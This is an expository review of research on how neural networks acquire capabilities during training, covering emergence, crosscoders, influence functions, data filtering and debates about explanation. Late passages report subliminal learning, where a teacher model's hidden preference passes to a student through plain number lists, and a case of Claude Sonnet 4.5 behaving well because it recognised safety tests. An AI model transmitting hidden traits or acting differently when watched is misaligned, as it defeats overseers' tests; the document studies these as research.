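Many reports of sudden capabilities come from comparing models of different sizes. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported abilities that seemed absent from small models and then appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rules created this impression. Barez and colleagues describe both sides of the dispute, which also applies to jumps during training.

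Suppose a model earns a point only if all ten tokens of an answer are correct. If each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a point is p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is correct | Chance that the whole answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The values in the first column rise gradually, but a researcher who looks only at the second might conclude that the model suddenly became able to do the task. A scoring rule that gave partial credit would show steady progress.

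This explains some reported jumps but not all. Barez and colleagues cite sharp changes in continuous measures, in the error on individual examples and in internal representations. The jump in grokking appears in the error on unseen sums as well as in accuracy, and the in-context learning score has no threshold. Averages can also hide jumps. POLCA, a method that groups training examples whose errors change in similar ways, has found concepts that a model learned abruptly while the overall error curve stayed smooth. If a model learns thousands of such concepts at different times, its overall improvement looks gradual.

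Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is therefore hard to defend on its strongest reading, which is that sudden capabilities are only artefacts of measurement. But grokking and induction heads both show that a real jump in a continuous score does not mean the mechanism appeared suddenly.

A model's outputs can also give the wrong date for a capability that formed gradually. The last set of weights in a language model, called the readout, converts the final activations into a score for each token, and these weights also change during training. Suppose the final activations are (1, 2), and the weights for "are" minus those for "is" are (1, −0.6). The score for "are" minus the score for "is" is then 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the model prefers "is". If training later changes the weight difference to (1, −0.4), the same activations give 0.2 and the model prefers "are", although it has learned nothing new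 about the sentence.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found this kind of delay in the Pythia language models. For phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", a probe could detect almost perfectly by step 512 whether the subject was singular or plural. At that point, the model with 6.9 billion weights still chose between the two verb forms no better than chance. The researchers also trained three much smaller models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A similar gap between a probe and the outputs closed by step 1,024 in two of them, but only by step 2,048 in the one with the slowest readout. All three finished with almost the same error. Each model was trained only once, so the exact timing is uncertain, but the experiment supports the idea that the readout's speed affects when an ability becomes visible.

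### Following features through training

To follow features that nobody has named, researchers need to recognise the same feature in different checkpoints. Training a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint would not work well, because even autoencoders trained on the same activations learn partly different features.

A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints at once:

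f = σ(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + b)

âₜ = Dₜf + cₜ

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations of the different checkpoints for the same word in the same text. The crosscoder combines them into a single list of feature strengths, f, with σ setting weak ones to zero. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations using a separate table of directions, Dₜ, for each checkpoint t. The same feature can therefore have different directions at different checkpoints. If its direction has almost no length at a checkpoint, the feature contributes almost nothing there.

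Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this method to 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models. To check that the length of a direction measures how well a feature has developed, they trained probes to detect the same features in each checkpoint. The probes tended to make fewer errors when the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

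Some features existed in the randomly initialized network and faded later. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before then, the model had mainly learned how common each word is and which words tend to follow one another. Some features appeared abruptly and others grew slowly. Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 and came from 100 features whose complexity another language model had rated.

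The researchers also connected features to the skill of matching a verb to its subject. To complete "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to ignore the singular noun "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark where a phrase such as "near the desk" ends. Different features were most important for the task at different points in training.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found similar turnover after a skill had stopped improving. They estimated how much each feature contributed to correct grammar at three checkpoints, then calculated each checkpoint's share of that feature's total. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from chance to above 90% by 4 billion tokens and stayed stable. Yet a feature for prepositions had 99% of its total contribution at the last checkpoint,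 after 286 billion tokens. Early features often detected fragments of words, such as "-ans", while later ones responded to broader classes, such as plural nouns for people.

In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features specific to one language gradually gave way to features shared by several. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they selected, and that people have to judge what each feature means.

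Crosscoders can also show a change that never happened. Many of them penalise the strength of each feature multiplied by the length of its direction, which favours dropping weak features from a checkpoint. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and a direction of length 0.05 at an early checkpoint, and the penalty is 0.1 times their product. Keeping the feature adds a penalty of 0.005, while leaving it out adds an error of 0.05² = 0.0025. The crosscoder will leave it out, and the feature will look as if it appeared later.

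*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) uses a version that keeps, on average, a fixed number of the strongest features, which removes this incentive. Barez and colleagues warn that false discoveries may remain, because a feature whose direction has only rotated can look like a new one. The results also depend on which checkpoints are included. When He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the readout weights of a Pythia model, they classed 24% of its features as fading early. The share fell to 0.02% when they left out the checkpoints before step 256.

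### Measuring change without features

The local learning coefficient is a measure of how precisely a model's weights have to be set. It comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different weights produce the same behaviour. Near a set of weights with minimal error, the volume V of weights whose error is within ε of that minimum shrinks roughly as

V ∝ ε^λ

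when ε becomes small, and λ is the coefficient. Suppose a model has one weight w and its error is w². The allowed range of w is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. If the error is w⁴, the range is proportional to the fourth root of ε, so λ is ¼. Making ε 100 times smaller narrows the range tenfold in the first case but only about threefold in the second. A low coefficient means that many small changes to the weights leave the model working almost as well, so it is in this sense simpler.

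Because the coefficient requires neither labels nor a known mechanism, it could in principle flag changes nobody was looking for. Barez and colleagues report that its estimated value changes at points in training that match known events, such as the formation of particular circuits. In a two-layer transformer, researchers calculated it separately for each attention head and found a previously undescribed circuit that memorises common groups of words. They did this by analysing a completed training run, however, and nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a jump before it happened. Estimating it for individual heads also takes a lot of computation, and the method has been shown to work only on very small models.

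### When the parts change and the skill stays

A capability can look stable from outside while the parts of the network that produce it change. Barez and colleagues cite research showing that this can happen in language models even when the underlying algorithm stays the same. Some induction heads later turn into heads that recognise which task a set of examples illustrates. In small networks, in-context learning can even disappear as the networks start storing the answers in their weights, while their error continues to fall. Researchers who confirm a mechanism at one checkpoint therefore need to check again before attributing it to an earlier or later one.

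Another run of the same training may take a different route. Researchers test this by repeating runs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. For the Pythia models, Barez and colleagues report that abilities and representations usually develop at similar stages, although some runs differ substantially. A capability's route can also depend on what else is forming in the network. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one second-layer head active, each head eventually learned the task, but the head that had emerged second in the full network was among the slowest.

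Most models have too few available checkpoints to study how a capability forms. The Pythia models have 154 each, but Ge and colleagues used only 32 because a crosscoder needs more memory and computation with each checkpoint added. A change that starts and finishes between two consecutive checkpoints in the analysis looks instantaneous.

### Forked training runs

To test whether one change in a model causes another, researchers can fork a training run. They start two or more continuations from the same checkpoint, change one factor in one of them, and compare the results. Since the continuations are identical up to that checkpoint, a difference between them must come from the change or from random variation. Researchers can measure this variation by running more continuations with different seeds.

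Experiments that change a model's training can test whether timing matters. Barez and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which poor-quality data left permanent weaknesses when used early in training, but not when used later. Researchers could not have discovered this sensitive period by studying only the finished networks. Other researchers have intervened directly on a mechanism by suppressing attention patterns that follow grammar in a language model that fills in missing words. This delayed the grammatical ability that normally appears after those patterns.

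Forks can also show when the outcome becomes settled. Let θ_A and θ_B be the final weights of two continuations. Researchers test the networks on the straight line between them,

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

for values of α from 0 to 1. If the error rises sharply along the line, there is a barrier between the two solutions. Continuations that start early in training and receive the data in different orders may end up on opposite sides of a barrier. Those that start later tend to have none between them, which suggests that small accidents no longer affect where training leads.

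A barrier between two networks only suggests that their mechanisms differ. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both leave the input unchanged, but the point halfway between them is (0, 0), which always outputs zero. There is a barrier even though the two networks do nearly the same thing with the signs reversed. Researchers usually try to account for such symmetries before comparing networks. The absence of a barrier does not prove that the mechanisms are the same either.

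### What a study of cell images would need

No published study appears to have traced how a cell-image model or a protein language model acquired information about structure during training. The closest case is the network that Singh and colleagues trained on handwritten characters. It received the pictures through another image network that was already trained, so the results cover how it learned to match and copy, but not how it learned to process images.

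Researchers could apply the earlier test for membrane-spanning helices to each checkpoint, with a probe to detect the helix and erasure to see whether the model uses that information. The results might look like this:

| Training step | Accuracy for "at a membrane or not" | Accuracy for "helix or fatty anchor" | Extra error after erasing the helix direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 0 |
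| 2,000 | 85% | 51% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 62% | 0 |
| 50,000 | 93% | 70% | 0.006 |

In this invented case, the untrained network already contains a little information about location but none about the helix. Information about the helix appears after most of the information about location, and the model starts to use the helix information later still. The model may have learned to recognise membranes first and then picked up subtler differences among the proteins there. The same order could also arise if the two abilities formed independently and the helix was harder to learn.

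Forking the training run at step 2,000 could help to decide between them. The researchers would erase the location direction at every later step in one continuation and a random direction in the other. If the ability to detect helices developed only in the second, location information probably helped it to form. They would have to check that the first continuation had not become worse at everything, for example by testing whether it still learned to recognise properties unrelated to location. They would also have to repeat the experiment with several seeds and check that the model had not rebuilt the location information along another direction.

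The developers would have to plan for this before training. The checkpoints would be easy to store, because a model with 100 million weights takes up about 0.4 gigabytes, and 150 checkpoints would take up 60 gigabytes. To fork a run properly, the developers would also need to save the order of the data and the running averages that common training methods keep for each weight, which roughly triples the total. If cell-image models resemble Pythia, where much changed in the first 1% of training, frequent checkpoints near the start would matter most. Repeating the training would be more demanding than storing checkpoints, because a fork intended to catch an ability before it forms has to start early and run almost to the end.

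## Origin: which training data a capability came from

Training examples drive every change in a model's weights, so part of explaining how a model learned something is finding out what it learned it from. Data attribution means estimating which training examples contributed to a given output or capability. It covers three questions:

1. Do the training data contain the information?
2. Which examples made the capability stronger?
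3. Would the capability disappear if those examples were missing?

A document can help a language model learn a fact without being necessary for it. Suppose two documents in the training data give the year in which a library opened. Both may have helped the model learn the year, but removing only one may not change what the model learns, because the other is still there. The data may also contain a lot of information that the model never learned.

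### Searching the training text

The method that takes the least computation is to search the training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo language models, whose developers publish all their training data. The tool searches 3.2 billion training documents for the longest passages that match the model's response word for word. It keeps the passages least likely to recur by chance and shows up to ten documents for each.

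Reading 4.6 trillion tokens for every response would take too long, so the researchers indexed every position in the training text in advance, in alphabetical order of the text starting there. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", so the two that start with "an" are next to each other. A search can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for the whole collection. Tracing a response took 4.5 seconds on average.

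In one example, an OLMo model solved a maths competition problem. One step of the model's working calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the tool found that step word for word in the training data. The model may have memorised the step, but it may also have worked it out or learned it from other documents. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause.

A missing match is also weak evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the tool no longer ranked the true source of longer passages first when researchers renamed the variables in the code. This kind of search would be almost useless for cell images, because two photographs of the same protein hardly ever match pixel for pixel.

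### Estimating influence from gradients

Gradient methods can find influential examples that look nothing like the output. A gradient is the list of rates at which an error changes with each weight. If a training example and a test question have similar gradients, a training step that lowers the error on one will also lower it on the other. A method called TracIn adds up this effect over saved checkpoints:

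TracIn(z, q) = Σ ηₜ ∇L(q, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

Here z is the training example, q is the question, θₜ stands for the weights at checkpoint t, and ηₜ is the step size.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the step size at one checkpoint is 0.1. The gradient is (1, 1) for the question, (3, 0) for training example A and (0, 2) for training example B. Example A scores 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 1 × 0) = 0.3 and example B scores 0.2. A training step on A would lower the error on the question by about 0.3, and a step on B would lower it by about 0.2. The full score is the sum of these results over all checkpoints, and does not account for how the gradients changed between them.

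Later training can undo the effect of a step. If many other examples need the first weight to stay where it is, they will push it back after the step on A. Influence functions allow for this by estimating how the finished model would differ if training had given one example slightly more weight:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The table H, called the Hessian, records how sharply the average training error curves upwards as the weights move away from their final values. Suppose the gradients are the same as before, the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, and the weights do not interact. A's influence is 3/10 = 0.3 and B's is 2/1 = 2, so B now has more influence than A. In a training set of 1,000 examples, removing B would raise the error on the question by about 2/1,000 = 0.002, and removing A would raise it by about 0.3/1,000 = 0.0003.

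The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Barez and colleagues describe a common shortcut, K-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this cuts a trillion entries to 2 million. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimates that ranking all the training data for a single question would still take about as much computation as the original training.

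The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the error, which rarely happens in large models. Researchers stabilise the calculation by adding a constant to the curvature, but the result then estimates how the model would respond if it had to stay close to its current weights and predictions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore advises against reading an influence score as a direct prediction of what retraining without the example would do.

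### Checking the estimates by retraining

Ruis and colleagues tested how useful the estimates are by removing the highest-scoring documents and retraining. They used GPT-2 Small and Wikipedia text, and trained five models for each result. The table gives the models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on passages not used in training.

| Documents removed | Chosen at random | Chosen by TracIn | Chosen by influence functions |
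|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.09 | 22.16 | 22.49 |
| 300 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |

Removing 300 documents selected by influence functions had about three times the effect of removing those selected by TracIn. However, TracIn used only the final checkpoint here, which put it at a disadvantage.

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses a broader test, based on 100 models that each trained on a different random half of the data. The test adds up the influence scores of the examples in each half, uses the totals to predict which models will do best on a question, and compares the predicted ranking with the real one. Another method, called datamodels, works out each example's influence from the results of many such training runs, without using gradients. It measures the effect of real changes to the data, but few developers could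 afford to use it on a large model.

The estimates have a mixed record in language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing data or changing its weight. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a benchmark on which no attribution method was best at every task.

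An example can also have a high influence score for an unexpected reason. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* with language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and a second after removing every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern. For the test sentences that only the first model got right, they checked whether the most influential training examples were among the removed sentences.

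For one pattern, which allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential training examples showed the same pattern. For words such as "himself", at most 30% did, although an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. Many of the other influential examples were still relevant. For instance, a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to use "himself".

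Facts were harder to trace. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the most influential sentences for a fact mentioned both things it connected, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Retraining suggests that errors in the tracing method don't fully explain this. When Sindlinger and colleagues retrained models without the sentences that mentioned both, and without many that mentioned only one, accuracy on facts the original data had covered fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filter probably missed some sentences, but the models may also have guessed many answers from related facts.

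### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to compare how language models answer factual questions with how they solve simple mathematical problems. They studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and ranked a sample of 5 million training documents for 40 questions of each kind.

For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one. For mathematical problems, the figures were 7% and zero, even though the sample contained some of the answers. The influential documents often showed how to solve that type of problem instead. For questions about the slope of a line, they included formulas and code for calculating a slope, and a document that influenced the answer to one question tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers.

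Individual documents usually had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. This fits the idea that models learn a procedure from many documents that each contribute a little. However, in the larger model, the top documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the total influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. The sample also covered only a small part of the training data, so it may have missed rare documents with a large effect. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the documents they found were clearly relevant.

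### Removing an area of knowledge

Only retraining can show directly whether a capability depends on certain data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, after removing text related to biological threats from some of the training sets.

The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a classifier to restore harmless documents in the final phase, so it removed only 4.96% there. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

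Always picking the longest answer in the usual multiple-choice test gave a score of 46%, where guessing would give 25%, so the researchers also scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. On this second test, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their performance in unrelated subjects did not suffer noticeably. They remained much less knowledgeable than the unfiltered model even after 10,000 steps of further training on text about the missing subject. However, when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could understand and use it.

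This is strong evidence that the knowledge came from the filtered documents, but the strict filter removed about one document in twelve, so it does not identify which ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well only for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data. Filtering out toxic text has worked less consistently, perhaps because a model can pick up a general tendency from many sources.

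Removing data can also change what a model learns from the rest. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting some people's personal information made a model memorise more of other people's. If one model is trained with certain data and another without it, differences between them may therefore come partly from what each learned from the data they share.

### Subliminal learning

Reading the right training examples usually shows what a model could have learned from them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an exception, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any response containing anything but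 numbers and separators, and trained a second copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.

When the animal was a wolf, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal was. The student mentioned them in 50.4% with the best settings for its standard prompt. The effect did not appear for dolphins, and it largely disappeared for wolves when the student's background instructions differed between training and testing.

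Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer worked when the teacher and student started from the same model. An invented model with one weight, w, shows why this could matter. The weight starts at 1, the model's score for some number is 2w, and its score for wolves is 3w. Making the teacher prefer wolves raises w to 1.1, so the scores become 2.2 and 3.3. A student that starts as an identical copy and learns only to match the teacher's number score must also raise w to 1.1, which raises its wolf score to 3.3. In a different model, the number score might still be 2w but the wolf score might be 6 − 3w. Learning the same number score would then lower the wolf score from 3 to 2.7.

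In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition with many pairs of small models. For each pair, they compared the students with control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference.

| Teacher and student (Pythia models, except the last row) | Students that exceeded every control | Median rise among those students |
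|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer through numbers can therefore happen without a shared starting point, but it is usually much weaker. In another set-up, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage.

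Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found it in a small Pythia model after training all the weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

The lists of numbers contain a trace of the teacher's preference, but a reader would not recognise it. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies as the first numbers in the teacher's lists. These preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier evidence that most of the transfer depends on the few places where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. Whether the data contain the information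 can therefore depend on the model, because the same frequencies may make one model prefer wolves but not another.

Capabilities can spread in this way too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students became better at counting letters and learned to predict the outputs of a random network, although the results depended heavily on the exact set-up. A text search would find no source for such a capability. Influence functions might identify the lists that contributed most, but reading those lists would not explain what the student learned.

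### Which cell pictures would matter

The pictures from which a cell-image model learns about protein structure may be just as uninformative to look at, and there may be too many to list. Suppose a million pictures raise a probe's accuracy at telling proteins with a membrane-spanning helix from proteins with a fatty anchor from 50% to 70%. If they all contribute equally, each adds 0.00002 percentage points, and a list of a thousand would explain only 0.02 points of the gain. If accuracy also varies by half a point between training runs, researchers would have to remove about 25,000 pictures to lower it by that much.

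Researchers could find out whether the knowledge is spread so thinly by adapting the method that Sindlinger and colleagues used. Suppose 200,000 of the million pictures show proteins with a helix. The researchers would train models on several versions of the collection and replace any helix pictures they removed with pictures of fatty-anchored proteins from the same membranes, so that the models still saw those membranes equally often. They would keep some protein families out of every version and use these to train and test the probes. The results might look like this:

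| Pictures removed | Accuracy for "helix or fatty anchor" |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| 200,000 pictures of other proteins, chosen at random | 69% |
| The 2,000 pictures with the highest influence scores | 69% |
| Half of the helix pictures | 65% |
| All the helix pictures | 55% |

In this invented case, the capability depends mostly on the helix pictures, but no short list of them explains it. If removing the top 2,000 had lowered accuracy to 55%, a short list would have been a good explanation. If accuracy had stayed at 69% without any helix pictures, the model would have to have learned the difference from other proteins, unless an untrained network could already detect it.

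With five random seeds for each version, the experiment would take 25 complete training runs. This is realistic for a small model, but not for one trained on tens of millions of images. Forking a single run partway through would take less compute, but the model would already have learned from the images it saw before the fork.

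## Explanation: what would count as an answer

Suppose a biologist, a hospital and the developers of a cell-image model all ask how the model came to know which proteins have a membrane-spanning helix. The biologist wants to learn which features of the pictures indicate the helix. The developers want to know which part of the training to repeat in their next model. The hospital wants to know whether the model will still be right about pictures from a different microscope. An answer that satisfies one of them may not help the others. Any answer will also have a limited range because, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a mechanistic explanation always concerns a particular behaviour on a particular set of inputs.

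### Four kinds of answer

An answer can describe the training set-up, the algorithm, the circuit or the history. The training set-up consists of the arrangement of the layers, the data, the task and the learning rule. The algorithm is the series of steps that the finished network follows, regardless of which parts carry them out. The circuit is the parts that carry out those steps and the connections between them. The history is the sequence of changes in the network during training.

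The network that learned to add on a clock with 113 numbers is a good comparison because researchers have at least a partial answer of each kind for it.

| Kind of answer | What it says about the network | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training set-up | A small transformer learned from 30% of the possible sums, with weight decay | How it adds |
| Algorithm | It places the numbers on five circles and combines their positions | Which weights do this, and how they formed |
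| Circuit | The first weights place the numbers on the circles, later layers combine the positions, and the last weights score the answers | Why training built these parts |
| History | It memorised the training sums, built the general method, then lost the memorised answers | How the general method produces a sum |

The training set-up was the same at step 2,000, when the network got most new sums wrong, as at step 14,000, when it got nearly all of them right, so the set-up cannot explain the difference without the training history. The algorithm does not explain how the network came to use it, because the same algorithm could describe a network whose designer had worked out the weights by hand. Even all four answers together do not fully explain why the weights formed circles.

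Simon and colleagues relate the study of networks to three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished: what a system computes, how it does so, and which physical parts carry out the computation. Tests of capability show what a network computes, while the algorithm and the circuit correspond to the second and third levels. Marr's levels describe a system as it is now, so they leave out its training set-up and history.

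### Is there a short explanation to find?

Some neuroscientists doubt that a trained network has an explanation short enough to be useful. They suggest describing the training set-up instead, a view that *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) reviews. The argument has four premises:

1. People understand something only if they have a description of it that is short enough to work with.
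2. The training recipe has such a description. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects.
3. The trained network has millions of weights, which hold what it learned about many kinds of object.
4. This knowledge consists of too many separate details to reduce to a few rules.

If all four are true, people can understand how to make the network but not the network itself.

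The fourth premise is the most doubtful. It fails for the network that adds on a clock, because a few lines of trigonometry summarise what its weights do. But addition has a short rule, and many other tasks may not. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about explaining networks, suggest trying to write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by the brightness of pixels. People turned to deep learning because they could not write such formulas.

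The second premise also leaves out the training data. A 100-line program takes up about 5 kilobytes and 100 million weights take up 400 megabytes, so the program is about 80,000 times shorter. But it cannot produce those weights without the data, and a million pictures of 100 kilobytes each take up 100 gigabytes, 250 times as much as the weights. The 2020 review raises this problem and adds that more compact descriptions may still exist, because only certain sets of weights make a network perform well and these may share a few essential properties.

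People cannot always use a short description. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes judging explanations partly by their length, but concedes that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which people do not have. Anyone with the code, the data and the starting weights could recreate a cell-image model exactly and still not know how it recognises a helix.

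Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is nevertheless emerging. They call it learning mechanics and want it to predict the results of training from what goes into it. It would describe overall quantities, as physics can describe a gas without following every molecule. They accept that it will leave out detail, because a fully detailed description would be as large as the thing it describes.

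Their evidence includes predictions that already work. Developers normally have to find a new best step size each time they make a network wider. Researchers used theory to work out how to scale the step size and other settings so that the best value for a narrow network stays nearly the best for a wide one, which lets developers tune a small model and reuse the result. Simon and colleagues also point to similarities between networks, such as image generators with different designs that can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. If many networks behave alike, the cause is probably something they share, which should be simpler to describe than any one network.

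This is a good argument that the results of training follow some simple laws, but a much weaker one that a particular network has a short explanation. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that learning mechanics will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own. A theory might predict how much a cell-image model's error will fall with twice as many pictures, without identifying anything the model detects in them. Existing theory cannot yet make even that prediction from first principles. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that most predictions about deep learning hold only in closely related settings, whereas the law of gravity covers both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit.

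Another optimistic reply, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed systems that people built. They are certainly easier to experiment on, but this does not make what they learned any simpler.

The argument about length is most convincing when applied to everything a network has learned. A single ability can have a short explanation even if the rest does not. A cell-image model's knowledge of helices has a short explanation if the model relies on one or two signs of a helix, but not if it relies on thousands of weak ones.

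### Does an explanation need the history?

Naomi Saphra distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way. She told Quanta Magazine that most researchers ask only how. In her essay for The Gradient, she compares them to the Europeans who once thought that a bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest. The bird fed the chick devotedly, so the belief fitted what people saw. It failed when biologists considered how cuckoos had evolved to exploit other birds.

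Her argument is partly about evidence. In some language models, words that are closely linked by grammar have similar representations. The model may have learned grammar, or the words may just occur together often, as "football" and "match" do. Training history can help us tell which. Models learn links between nearby words first, and they learn longer links more easily when they can build them from familiar short phrases. We would expect this if they were learning grammatical structure.

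Saphra also thinks that interventions on a finished model can mislead. If switching off a neuron makes a model worse at French, the neuron may have a role in French, or it may just interact strongly with many other parts of the model. A role in French is more likely if the neuron and the ability appeared at the same point in training. Researchers can also train a model many times and check whether the runs that share an internal structure are the ones that handle new inputs in a particular way. In the 2026 podcast *Training Is Nothing Like Learning with Naomi Saphra (Harvard)*, she still maintains that interpretability requires studying training.

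One objection is that people can understand a machine without knowing its history. Someone who takes a watch apart can work out how it keeps time without knowing who assembled it or in what order. Similarly, two networks with the same design and identical weights will respond identically to every input and intervention, even if their training differed. A network's history therefore cannot change the correct account of how the finished network works.

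The objection shows that not every explanation must include the history, but Saphra does not claim that it must. Her point about evidence still holds, because researchers with several plausible accounts of a network can use the history to choose between them. The objection also applies only to explanations of how a model works, since explaining how a model came to know something requires describing how it changed.

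### Complete understanding or practical use

Researchers disagree about how much they should try to explain. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI, giving a personal view, defends the goal of fully understanding networks. Gao compares testing a model from outside to looking for a software fault by printing one value at a time, and understanding its mechanism to using a debugger, which shows what the whole program is doing. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's, and argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on new systems, or to give some warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

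Gao admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests. In one such test, researchers write down when each feature should be active, replace the model's real activations with predictions from those descriptions, and check whether the model still works as well. Gao proposes starting with easier tests and making them harder as methods improve.

*AlgZoo* shows how far away complete understanding is. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released this collection of networks in January 2026 as a challenge to researchers pursuing that goal. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32. ARC's standard is demanding, so researchers may still be able to explain some things about larger networks, but the result suggests that size is not the only obstacle.

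A commenter on Gao's post questions whether the goal is possible. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer, which would require knowing about the whole model.

Neel Nanda, first author of the study of the 113-number clock, has moved away from seeking complete understanding. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he said that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. That December, his team at Google DeepMind set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now picks practical tasks that stand in for a larger safety goal, tries the simplest methods first, and judges its understanding by how much that understanding helps with the task.

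The team changed course partly because newer models show more behaviour that matters for safety, and partly because it was disappointed by progress towards complete reverse-engineering. Its work on sparse autoencoders also convinced it that practical tests are essential. It spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but found it hard to judge how useful the improvements were. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected probes built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, which is what a biologist might want from a cell-image model.

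Google DeepMind's favourite example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well because it recognised them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Their understanding of the model's internals was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the test result was wrong.

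Success on a practical task can mislead too. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model says outright that it is about to lie. This detector could score perfectly in a test but miss real deception. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that researchers should therefore state the conditions under which they expect a method to keep working, which requires some account of cause and effect.

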